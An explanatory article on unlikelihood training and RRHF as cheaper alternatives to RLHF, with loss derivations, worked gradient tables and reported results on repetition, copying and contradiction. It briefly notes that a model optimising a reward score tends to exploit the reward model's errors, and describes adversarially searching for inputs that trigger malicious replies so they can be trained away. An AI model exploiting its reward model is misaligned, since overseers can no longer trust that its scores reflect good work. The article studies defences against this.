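# Unlikelihood training and RRHF: aligning language models by penalising bad text and ranking responses

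## What problem do unlikelihood training and RRHF address?

Standard training gives a language model text to imitate, but no examples of text to avoid and no ratings showing which responses are better. Unlikelihood training and RRHF each try to fill this gap by adding a term to the loss, the number that training drives down, while otherwise leaving ordinary supervised training in place. Unlikelihood training penalises a model for giving high probability to words it should not produce. RRHF (short for "Rank Responses to align Human Feedback") trains a model to give well-rated responses higher probability than badly rated ones. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it is expensive and hard to get working.

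### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes some text and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose only three tokens could follow "You are very": "kind" with a logit of 2, "helpful" with 1 and "stupid" with 0. Their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

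The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners use logarithms. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of −4.61. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-probability, −1.54. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, here 4.64, which is roughly the score of a model that chose evenly among four or five tokens at every step. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability per token.

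Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network so that the training text becomes as probable as possible. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write its loss, for a single text, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under a model with parameters $\theta$.

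Maximum likelihood training raises the logit of the token that came next in the training text, in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the text reads "You are very helpful", then "helpful" gets a push of +0.755, "kind" gets −0.665 and "stupid" gets −0.090. Training therefore pushes the harmless alternative down about seven times as hard as the insult. It lowers the probability of some tokens only as a by-product, with no information about which of them would be bad, and it makes the insult more probable where the training text contains it.

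Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to an existing model, using example responses to prompts. Developers usually compute the loss only over the response and treat the prompt as context, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data. Better examples make a better model, but they are all still positive. An answer that no demonstrator wrote is absent from the data, whether it is dangerous or good.

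Supervised learning can teach coherence or safety where the data represent them well, but it does not optimise such whole-response qualities directly, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) notes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the loss on held-out examples. Yet further passes, up to sixteen, improved people's ratings of the responses, even though the models now assigned lower likelihood to the held-out examples.

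Welleck and colleagues go further and attribute the repetition common in generated text at the time to the likelihood objective itself. Their model's top choice for the next token repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the next word in human text did so 49% of the time. They argue that the objective fits the whole probability distribution, whereas a program that always picks the most probable token depends only on the top of it. The objective also scores one token at a time, so it doesn't correct the errors that accumulate when a model continues its own text. They acknowledge other possible causes, including the network architecture and the nature of human language, but call likelihood a primary factor.

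### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, which supplies the missing information about what a model should not write. Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps that became the template for later work.

They began with SFT: about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Next came the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, trained so that the number tracks human preference. For this step the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. For each pair the loss is

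$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Behind this lies the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between two underlying scores. The human signal is noisy, for what it's worth: the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

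The last step uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model generates a response to a new prompt, and the reward model scores it. PPO then raises the probability of the response's tokens if the response is better than expected and lowers it if the response is worse. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

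A model that chases a reward score will tend to find whatever the reward model gets wrong. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\tilde{R}(x, y) = R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the response's probability under the model in training, $\rho$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response has a reward of 2.0 and its log-probability has risen from −30 under the reference model to −20 under the model in training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 1.0, which reduces the reward to 1.0. Averaged over the model's own responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so papers often call the penalty the KL term.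 In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the penalty the model in training can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

PPO is complicated to run. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) count four models that it must hold in memory at once: the model being trained (called the policy), the reward model, the reference model and a value model. The value model estimates how much reward to expect, so that PPO can measure whether a response did better or worse than expected. It can be a small extra output layer instead of a full network, so four is the upper end. PPO also has many settings to tune, and developers must generate new text throughout training.

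### The DPO shortcut

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, removes most of this machinery. They start from the same goal as PPO, high reward minus the drift penalty. Mathematicians can write down the ideal solution to that problem: it is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Turn the equation around and the reward becomes $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the ideal model and the reference model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. Put the result into the reward-model loss above and there is no longer any need for a separate reward model:

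$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference dataset, where each entry contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. $h_w$ is the log-ratio between the two models for the preferred response, and $h_l$ is the log-ratio for the rejected one. $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, and $\beta$ has the same role as in the drift penalty.

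At the start of DPO training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. DPO needs both models but generates no text during training.

### Two simpler losses

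Unlikelihood training requires even less, only text that a person or a rule has marked as bad. The marked tokens are called negative candidates, and the loss adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ for each candidate, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. The usual likelihood term still raises the probability of the correct tokens. No one has to compare responses or train a reward model. The original work didn't need human labels either. Welleck and colleagues wanted to reduce repetition, so they used the tokens that had already appeared in the text as negative candidates, excluding the correct next token.

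Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens it penalises. The penalty is large for a token to which the model assigns a high probability and close to zero for one that already has a low probability. The name can be misread to mean that the method penalises tokens that are already unlikely. The original paper's abstract contributes to this misreading by referring to forcing "unlikely generations" to have lower probability. The introduction is clearer, and describes an update on tokens "otherwise assigned too high a probability".

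RRHF needs several responses to the same prompt, ranked from better to worse. They can come from the model itself, another model or a human writer. RRHF scores each response by its length-normalised log-probability under the model being trained, and applies a ranking loss whenever a worse response scores above a better one. It also adds an SFT loss on the best response. Yuan and colleagues generate the responses before training starts, so the standard setting needs only one model in memory during training.

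| Method | What it learns from | Models in memory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Good responses | 1 | No |
| Unlikelihood training | Text to imitate, plus tokens marked as bad | 1 | No |
| PPO | Its own responses, scored by a reward model | 4 | Yes |
| DPO | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected response | 2 | No |
| RRHF | Several ranked responses per prompt | 1 or 2 | No |

Both methods are alternatives to RLHF in a limited sense. RRHF still learns from human preferences, and it often still needs a reward model to rank the responses. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues used one trained on human comparisons. RRHF does without reinforcement learning, the value model and, in its basic form, the reference model. They justify leaving out the reference model by arguing that PPO samples from a model that keeps changing, whereas RRHF samples before training, so the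 KL term drops out. This is only partly reassuring. Training on a fixed set of responses prevents the model from finding new flaws in the reward model, but the basic RRHF loss doesn't measure how far the model has moved from where it started, and only the SFT term limits that movement.

Unlikelihood training is an alternative to RLHF in an even looser sense, because its inventors wanted to fix dull and repetitive text, not replace RLHF. It belongs here because it can lower the probability of any text a developer identifies, including harmful text.

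### Order of events and present use

Welleck and colleagues published unlikelihood training in August 2019, well before InstructGPT. They related their loss to earlier methods that also penalise bad output, such as the structured perceptron and "negative training", which He and Glass had just used against generic and malicious replies in dialogue. Yuan and colleagues published RRHF in April 2023, with a ranking loss adapted from work on summarisation. DPO came out a month later, so they aimed to match PPO rather than DPO.

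Of these methods, DPO is the one that became standard. *WildTrace*, from October 2026, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of current post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. For reinforcement learning, it singles out GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used successor to PPO that has no value model. Srivastava and Aggarwal find that RLHF is still dominant for alignment, while a newer form of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, improves step-by-step reasoning.

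Neither unlikelihood training nor RRHF is on these lists. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare seven other preference-learning methods and mention RRHF only as a method that uses rankings of several responses. One of the seven, SimPO, scores responses by length-normalised log-probability without a reference model, as RRHF did in 2023.

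## How does unlikelihood training lower the probability of unwanted words?

Unlikelihood training applies its penalty at every position in the text, alongside the ordinary likelihood loss. Welleck and colleagues write the combined loss at position $t$ as

$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{C}^t$ is the set of negative candidates and $\alpha$ is a weight that the developer chooses. With $\alpha$ at 1, a candidate with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss. A candidate at 0.5 adds 0.69, one at 0.7 adds 1.20 and one at 0.99 adds 4.61.

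### Where the negative candidates come from

The default candidates are the earlier tokens, except the correct next one. If the text so far is "the dog chased the cat and the" and the next word is "cat", the candidates are "the", "dog", "chased" and "and". "Cat" is excluded because people repeat words for good reasons, and penalising the correct word would make one term of the loss lower its probability while the other raised it.

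A short program can build this set from raw text, without human labels. Welleck and colleagues expect training with it to make wrong repeats less probable, because any repeat must come from the earlier text. They also expect common words to become less probable, since these are nearly always in the earlier text and models of the time overused them.

The rule is crude because it makes a candidate of every token that occurred earlier and doesn't come next, though no one has judged any of them to be bad. Welleck and colleagues train on sequences of 1,536 tokens, so late in a sequence the set of candidates can contain hundreds of tokens, including "the", "of" and the comma. The method is workable because most candidates have a tiny probability at any given position and so add almost nothing to the loss.

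Developers can substitute any other set of tokens. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take wrong maths solutions to which the model gave a high probability and penalise every token in them. A program identifies the wrong solutions by checking their final answers.

### What the penalty does to the logits

Training changes probabilities by way of the logits, so the effect of the penalty depends on how it moves each logit. The derivation takes two steps. First, when a candidate's probability $p$ rises slightly, the penalty $-\log(1-p)$ rises $1/(1-p)$ times as much. Second, the softmax function determines how $p$ responds to the logits. As *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) sets out, the rate is $p(1-p)$ for the candidate's own logit and $-p\,p_j$ for the logit of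 another token with probability $p_j$. Multiply the two steps together, reverse the sign because training moves downhill, and the pushes are

$$\text{candidate: } -\alpha\,p \qquad\qquad \text{any other token } j\text{: } +\alpha\,p_j\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The likelihood term also adds its usual push to each token's logit, which is 1 minus the token's probability for the correct token and the negative of the token's probability for every other token.

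Suppose a position has four possible tokens and $\alpha = 1$. The correct token has a probability of 0.10, and an unwanted repeat has 0.70. The other two tokens, neither correct nor on the candidate list, have 0.15 and 0.05. For the repeat, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33.

| Token | Probability | Push from likelihood | Push from penalty | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.23 | +1.13 |
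| Unwanted repeat | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −1.40 |
| Bystander A | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.35 | +0.20 |
| Bystander B | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on the repeat and also increases the upward push on the correct token. If a single training step added these pushes to the logits in full, likelihood training alone would lower the repeat's probability from 0.70 to 0.45 and raise the correct token's from 0.10 to 0.32. With the penalty, the repeat would fall to 0.24 and the correct token would rise to 0.43. This is only an illustration, because real training takes small steps and adjusts parameters that all tokens share.

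Bystander A would rise from 0.15 to 0.25, ahead of the repeat, although no one has judged it to be a good continuation. The penalty pushes each bystander up in proportion to its current probability, so A gets three times as large a push as B. As a result, A goes from three times as probable as B to 3.4 times, whereas likelihood alone would have reduced the ratio to 2.7. The penalty on the repeat makes A more probable even if A is a false statement or an insult.

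The penalty doesn't single out the correct token either. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) compares the gradients of several losses, and for unlikelihood training it divides tokens into only two groups, the negative candidates and all others. The correct token is in the second group, and only the likelihood term favours it over the rest. Mu and colleagues describe their penalty as shifting probability from wrong solutions towards potentially correct ones. But they apply it only to wrong solutions, with no correct next token at the same position, so the probability goes to whichever alternatives the model already prefers, whether or not they are correct.

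The combined loss raises the logits of words other than the target and the penalised candidate only when the candidate's probability $p$ exceeds $1/(1+\alpha)$. The total push on the logit of such a word, with probability $p_j$, is $-p_j\big(1 - \alpha\,p/(1-p)\big)$. With $\alpha$ at 1, the threshold is 0.5, as Welleck and colleagues point out. Below the threshold, these logits still fall, but by less than they would under likelihood training alone.

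With several negative candidates, the penalties add up, and each one also pushes the other candidates up. Suppose bystander A were a second negative candidate. Its own penalty would push its logit down by 0.15, but the penalty on the repeat would still push it up by 0.35. The likelihood term would take off another 0.15, leaving a net upward push of 0.05 on an unwanted token. This corrects itself over time, since the upward push shrinks as the repeat loses probability. But in the short run, the loss mainly lowers the most probable negative candidate and can raise less probable ones.

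#### Can the pushes explode?

The penalty goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, and Mu and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 99, and they conclude that the pushes on all the other logits become about a hundred times larger than normal. They therefore set $\alpha$ to 0.0001.

This argument seems mistaken, at least as a claim about the logits. The factor grows without limit, but it multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which add up to only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The upward pushes therefore total 0.99, equal to the downward push on the candidate. However confident the model is, the pushes from a single penalty never add up to more than $\alpha$ in either direction. A small weight may still be wise in their setting, because they penalise every token of long solutions made up largely of ordinary words, and the smallest of the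 three weights they tried worked best.

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes exploding gradients, although its own derivation gives a push proportional to $p$. Its more convincing point is that such a push is largest for near-certain tokens, which are mostly punctuation, prepositions and the ends of fixed phrases. If one of these tokens gets into the candidate set by mistake, it receives almost the maximum push.

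To fix this, they pass the penalty through the logistic function, which turns it into $1/(2-p)$. The push on the candidate's logit becomes $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, before they apply a separate weight computed for each token. This push is greatest when $p$ is two-thirds and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. At $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the standard penalty. The drawback is that training barely corrects a model that is almost certain of a real mistake.

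### Compared with minimising the log-probability

A more obvious way to make a token less probable is to minimise its log-likelihood, $\log p$. This pushes the token's own logit down by $1-p$ and every other logit up by $p_j$. Unlikelihood training pushes the logits in the same direction, but its pushes are $p/(1-p)$ times as large.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from the unlikelihood penalty | Push from minimising log p |
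|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.999 |

The unlikelihood penalty pushes hard against a token the model is likely to produce, and more weakly as the token becomes rare. Minimising $\log p$ instead pushes weakly when the model is nearly sure of the token, and hardest when the token's probability is close to zero. $\log p$ also has no lower limit. It is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01, −9.2 at 0.0001, and keeps falling, whereas the unlikelihood penalty can't go below zero.

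The difference is starkest for a word that is sometimes right. Suppose that in some context an earlier word really does come next 40% of the time. It is then the correct token in 40% of cases and a negative candidate in the other 60%. Likelihood training alone would settle on a probability of 0.40. If the word really comes next with frequency $q$, the loss with the unlikelihood penalty is lowest at

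$$p = \frac{q}{q + (1+\alpha)(1-q)}$$

which is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.40 and $\alpha$ is 1. So unlikelihood training makes the model underestimate repeats on purpose, but a legitimate repeat keeps a reasonable probability. Replace the penalty with $\log p$ at the same weight and there is no balance point at all. The 60% of cases that push the word down outweigh the 40% that push it up, however low its probability gets, and training drives it towards zero.

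He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, minimised $\log p$ a few months before unlikelihood training appeared. In theory, their penalty also fades as a bad reply becomes rarer. They start from the expected rate of bad replies when the model samples from its own probabilities, and the gradient of that rate averages over the bad replies the model produces, so rare ones seldom enter the average. In practice, they don't wait for bad replies to turn up by chance, and they rely on stopping rules instead of this fading.

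For malicious replies, He and Glass wrote a list of 500 target sentences, such as "no one will help you". A search algorithm looks for an input that makes the trained model give a target a probability above a threshold. Training then lowers the target's log-probability for that input and performs an ordinary likelihood update on a normal exchange. This cycle repeats until the search no longer finds such an input. For dull replies such as "I don't know", they monitor what the model generates during training and penalise a reply only while it makes up more than a set share of recent output, for example 1%.

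He and Glass penalised whole sentences, so harmless words that appear in many malicious sentences, such as "you" and "are", sometimes ended up with low probabilities even in normal text. To prevent this, He and Glass exempted the most common words, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" is penalised. In the experiments on dull replies, the marker that ends a sentence was in every negative example. The model learned to avoid it and produced long, ungrammatical replies until they cut the penalty on that marker to a tenth. The choice of which tokens to penalise matters under either loss, so these problems don't all come from $\log p$. Unlikelihood training would also penalise the end marker if it were on the candidate list, and would penalise it more strongly wherever the model gave it a high probability.

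### Training on the model's own text

Everything so far concerns what Welleck and colleagues call token-level training, in which the text before each position comes from a human writer. Their sequence-level version has the model generate text and then penalises the repetition in it. One update goes as follows:

1. Take the first 50 tokens of a passage from the training data.
2. Have the model continue it for 100 tokens, choosing the most probable token each time.
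3. Find every n-gram (a run of $n$ consecutive tokens) in the continuation that has already occurred, and mark the tokens in the repeat as negative candidates.
4. Apply the penalty $-\log(1-p)$ to each marked token at the position where the model chose it.

Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) give pseudocode for the procedure in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*. The pseudocode averages the loss over all positions in the continuation and all passages in the batch, counting positions without a marked token as zero.

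In the original experiments, one of the ordinary model's continuations repeats the sentence "We're going to crash". The first occurrence is not penalised, but from the second onwards its tokens become candidates for the penalty. Each position has at most one candidate, the token the model has just chosen, whereas token-level training can produce hundreds. Because that token was the model's top choice, it will often have had a high probability, which is where the unlikelihood penalty is strongest. This addresses the criticism that likelihood training puts too little emphasis on the top of the distribution.

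The sequence-level loss can't be used alone, because it doesn't raise the probability of any correct tokens. A continuation made of random words with no repeats would get a perfect score. Welleck and colleagues therefore mix it with the loss used in initial training, which is either plain likelihood or the token-level unlikelihood objective. Each update uses one or the other with equal probability. This stage takes 1,500 updates in total, after up to 150,000 in initial training. The small number limits the computation needed, since the model has to generate its continuations one token at a time. When they applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a single graphics processor, they needed 10,000 updates because the batches were smaller.

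#### Why the model's own text matters

Token-level training uses only contexts that people wrote, which rarely contain loops. Welleck and colleagues found that about 0.5% of the n-grams in human continuations are repeats, against 43% in those of their ordinary model. Once the model has written "We're going to crash" three times, it has produced a context that almost never appears in the training data, so neither the likelihood term nor the token-level penalty has had much chance to shape what it writes next. Sequence-level training exposes the model to such contexts and lowers the probability that it will repeat the phrase again.

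A variant in the paper's appendix suggests that this exposure accounts for much of the improvement by itself. Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens that the model generated, instead of looking for repeats. When the model always chose its most probable token, repetition of four-token runs still fell by 41%, compared with 70% when the penalised tokens came from actual repeats. One plausible reason is that the tokens in a loop tend to have very high probabilities, so even a random penalty affects them most. But penalising 90% of the tokens didn't reduce repetition at all when the model generated text in the same way.

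Repetition is an easy target because a program can identify the exact tokens at fault. Lagutin and colleagues argue that negative examples may be hard to construct for other faults, such as toxicity and bias, where a developer may have only a score from a separate classifier. They propose adding a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model generates a batch of continuations, and each gets a reward. In their experiments, the reward is 1 minus the continuation's share of repeated four-token runs. Training then raises the log-probability of the continuations with above-average rewards and lowers that of the others.

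For a below-average continuation, this amounts to minimising $\log p$ on every token in it, including the harmless ones. Unlike the unlikelihood penalty, the method doesn't target specific tokens, and its push doesn't fade as a token's probability falls, but it needs only a score. Lagutin and colleagues use it alongside the unlikelihood penalty and tested it only on repetition. They also tried PPO for the same purpose, but the model's perplexity on held-out text became unstable.

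## Does unlikelihood training cure repetition and contradiction?

Unlikelihood training removes most word-for-word repetition from the output of small language models, though it raises perplexity modestly. There is less evidence that it cures contradiction. The penalty teaches a model to assign low probability to contradictory sentences, but its developers didn't measure whether the model then contradicts itself less often in conversation. Their claim that the likelihood objective is the main cause of repetition is also doubtful.

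### Repetition in Wikipedia text

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They then gave it 50-token prompts from held-out articles and had it write 100 more tokens. Their main measure is the share of four-token runs in the continuation that are duplicates:

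$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct four-token runs}}{\text{number of four-token runs}}$$

"We are going to crash we are going to crash" contains seven four-token runs, of which five are distinct, so it scores 1 − 5/7, or 0.29.

They generated text mainly with greedy decoding and beam search. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search extends several partial continuations at once, ten in this case, and returns the one with the best overall score.

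| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| Both | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | .006 | – |

These figures come from the September 2019 version of the paper, which preceded the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020.

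The paper's headline figure is a 97% reduction in repetition, but this compares the ordinary model under greedy decoding with the fully trained model under beam search. When both models use the same decoding method, the reduction is 87% for greedy decoding and just under 98% for beam search. Most of the reduction comes from the sequence-level stage, which doesn't raise perplexity on its own. The token-level loss raises it from 25.64 to 26.72.

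Unlikelihood training is better at stopping loops than at reducing the model's tendency to predict recent words. The share of its top next-token predictions that repeat a recent token fell only from 62.7% to 60.9% with sequence-level training alone, and to 55.9% with both losses, about halfway to the 48.7% found in human text.

A simpler way to avoid loops is to stop always choosing the most probable token. Nucleus sampling picks at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the ordinary model's repetition was only .015. The model with full unlikelihood training scored .0007 in the same setting, well below human text, which isn't obviously an improvement. However, sampling is less accurate than greedy decoding. Given the preceding human text, it picked the true next word about 29% of the time, compared with 40% for greedy decoding.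 Unlikelihood training is therefore most useful where a developer wants the model's most probable output, as in translation.

#### GPT-2 and the reinforcement-learning variant

Sequence-level training also reduced repetition in a model that others had already trained, the medium-sized GPT-2, from .506 to .042 under greedy decoding. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia articles only reduced it to .460, so familiarity with the articles explains little of the improvement.

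Fine-tuning with the unlikelihood penalty lowered perplexity from 20.75 to 18.49, and Welleck and colleagues report that it maintained the language model's quality. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered perplexity further, to 15.82. The penalised model's perplexity is 17% higher than this fairer baseline, though some of the gap may exist because some updates optimised the penalty instead of likelihood.

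Lagutin and colleagues reduced repetition further by adding a reinforcement-learning reward to the penalty. On the small GPT-2 with greedy decoding, plain sequence-level unlikelihood training had an average repetition score of .056 over five runs (standard deviation .033). Their combined method scored .005 in its best setting, about the human level, with almost the same perplexity. On the medium model, plain unlikelihood training scored .024 and the combined method .011.

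This advantage mostly disappears with sampling. At a nucleus threshold of 0.9, the two methods tied on both models. Neither method changed the model's tendency to repeat recent words. On the medium GPT-2, 48.8% of top choices repeated a recent token after either method, compared with 48.9% after likelihood training alone.

### What human judges preferred

A low repetition score doesn't guarantee good text, so Welleck and colleagues showed crowdworkers a prompt with two continuations and asked which was more natural. Other language-processing researchers also judged some of the comparisons, without being told which model wrote each continuation. One of the alternatives to unlikelihood training was beam blocking, which stops the model from repeating any four-token sequence.

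| Full method compared with | Crowdworkers choosing the full method | Experts choosing the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, beam search | 82% (41 of 50) | – |
| Ordinary model, nucleus sampling | 59% (47 of 80) | 83% (30 of 36) |
| Ordinary model, beam blocking | 60% (50 of 84) | 74% (25 of 34) |
| Human text | 36% (26 of 72) | – |

The 82% is the least informative of these results, because the ordinary model repeats itself most under beam search. The comparisons with nucleus sampling and beam blocking matter more, since developers were already using both. In those comparisons, the experts' preference was statistically significant but the crowdworkers' was not. There were few experts, and they already knew how language models tend to fail.

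The screening of crowdworkers may also have favoured the method, because it selected people who notice and dislike repetition. About 63% of workers failed at least one quality check and were excluded from the results. To pass two of the three checks, workers had to prefer human text to a greedy continuation from the ordinary model, and one of those continuations repeats "a film of the highest order" over and over.

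With samples this small, the results don't form a consistent order. The model with sequence-level training alone tied with human text, 30 to 30, while the full method lost to human text, 26 to 46. Yet the full method slightly outperformed the sequence-level model in a direct comparison, 38 to 27.

### Copying, common words and contradiction in dialogue

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to conversation. Their team overlapped heavily with the original one. They started from a dialogue model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and fine-tuned it with a different set of negative candidates for each fault.

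To reduce copying and repetition, the researchers used the sequence-level penalty on repeated runs of words and extended it to runs copied from the conversation. The largest improvement was on ELI5, a dataset of long answers to questions. The ordinary model scored .617 for repetition within an answer, compared with .010 for people, and the penalty reduced the model's score to .055. Word overlap with human answers rose from .130 to .183, and across 150 comparisons human judges significantly preferred the penalised model's answers.

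Results were more mixed on Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker draws on a supplied passage. Penalising copying reduced the share of copied runs from .441 to .229, compared with .160 for people, but increased repetition within the reply from .014 to .037. Penalising both faults reduced both compared with no penalty, to .313 for copying and .009 for repetition, but the model copied more than with the copying penalty alone.

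Copying remained a problem in later models fine-tuned with likelihood alone. In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that, on the same dataset, 46% of replies from a large GPT-2 contained a run of 16 tokens from the supplied passage, against 7% of human replies. They argue against penalising every token in the passage, because a good reply needs some of them. Their version penalises only the passage token to which the model gives the highest probability, $p$, and weights the penalty by $\cos((1-p)\pi)+1$. The weight is 2 when $p$ is 1 and falls to 0 as $p$ does.

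#### Overused words

Here Li, Roller and colleagues penalise every token the model generates, with a weight that depends on how much the model overuses it:

$$\beta(c) = p_{\text{model}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(c)}{p_{\text{human}}(c)}$$

where $p_{\text{model}}(c)$ is the token's share of the model's recent output and $p_{\text{human}}(c)$ is its share of human text. A token that makes up 5% of the model's output but 4% of human text gets a weight of 0.011. Tokens that the model doesn't overuse get no penalty. Because the weights are so small, the researchers tried values of the overall multiplier $\alpha$ up to 1,000.

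The most common words, which account for 40% of human usage, made up 49% of the ordinary model's output. Their share fell to 43% with $\alpha$ at 100 and to 40% with $\alpha$ at 1,000. The paper describes the harm to other metrics as small, which seems generous for the strongest setting, where perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4 and word overlap with human replies fell from .199 to .174. The rarest words, which account for 10% of human usage, rose from 6.8% to only 7.3% of the output. Human judges significantly preferred talking to the penalised models at the two values of $\alpha$ the researchers tested with them.

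#### Contradiction

To reduce contradictions, Li, Roller and colleagues needed human labels. They took these from Dialogue NLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They used likelihood training on the pairs that were consistent or neutral, and penalised every token in the second sentence of the contradictory pairs.

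The ordinary model gave contradictory sentences an average perplexity of 12.5 and neutral ones 36.7, which means it assigned contradictions much higher probability. The researchers attribute this to shared wording, since a contradiction often reuses most of the sentence it contradicts. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9 and that of neutral sentences to 39.4. Given one sentence of each kind, the trained model assigned the neutral one higher probability 78% of the time, up from 18% before training. In full dialogues, a more realistic test, the figure rose from 37% to 70%.

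The penalty's effect on a sentence depended on what the speaker had said earlier. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they do not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said they do.

The ordinary model never trained on Dialogue NLI, which weakens the comparison because the good examples might explain part of the improvement. This seems unlikely in the two-sentence test. The perplexity of the consistent and neutral sentences rose slightly, so the gain came from the contradictions becoming less probable.

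A bigger problem is that all these tests use ready-made sentences from the same dataset. They show that the model can tell the two kinds apart, but a 30% error rate in full dialogues is still high, and a model that gives one contradiction a low probability may still produce others. Contradiction also persisted in much larger systems. *Know When to Stop* (2026), a paper on reducing wasted reasoning, cites a 2024 finding of contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences.

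### Does the likelihood objective cause repetition?

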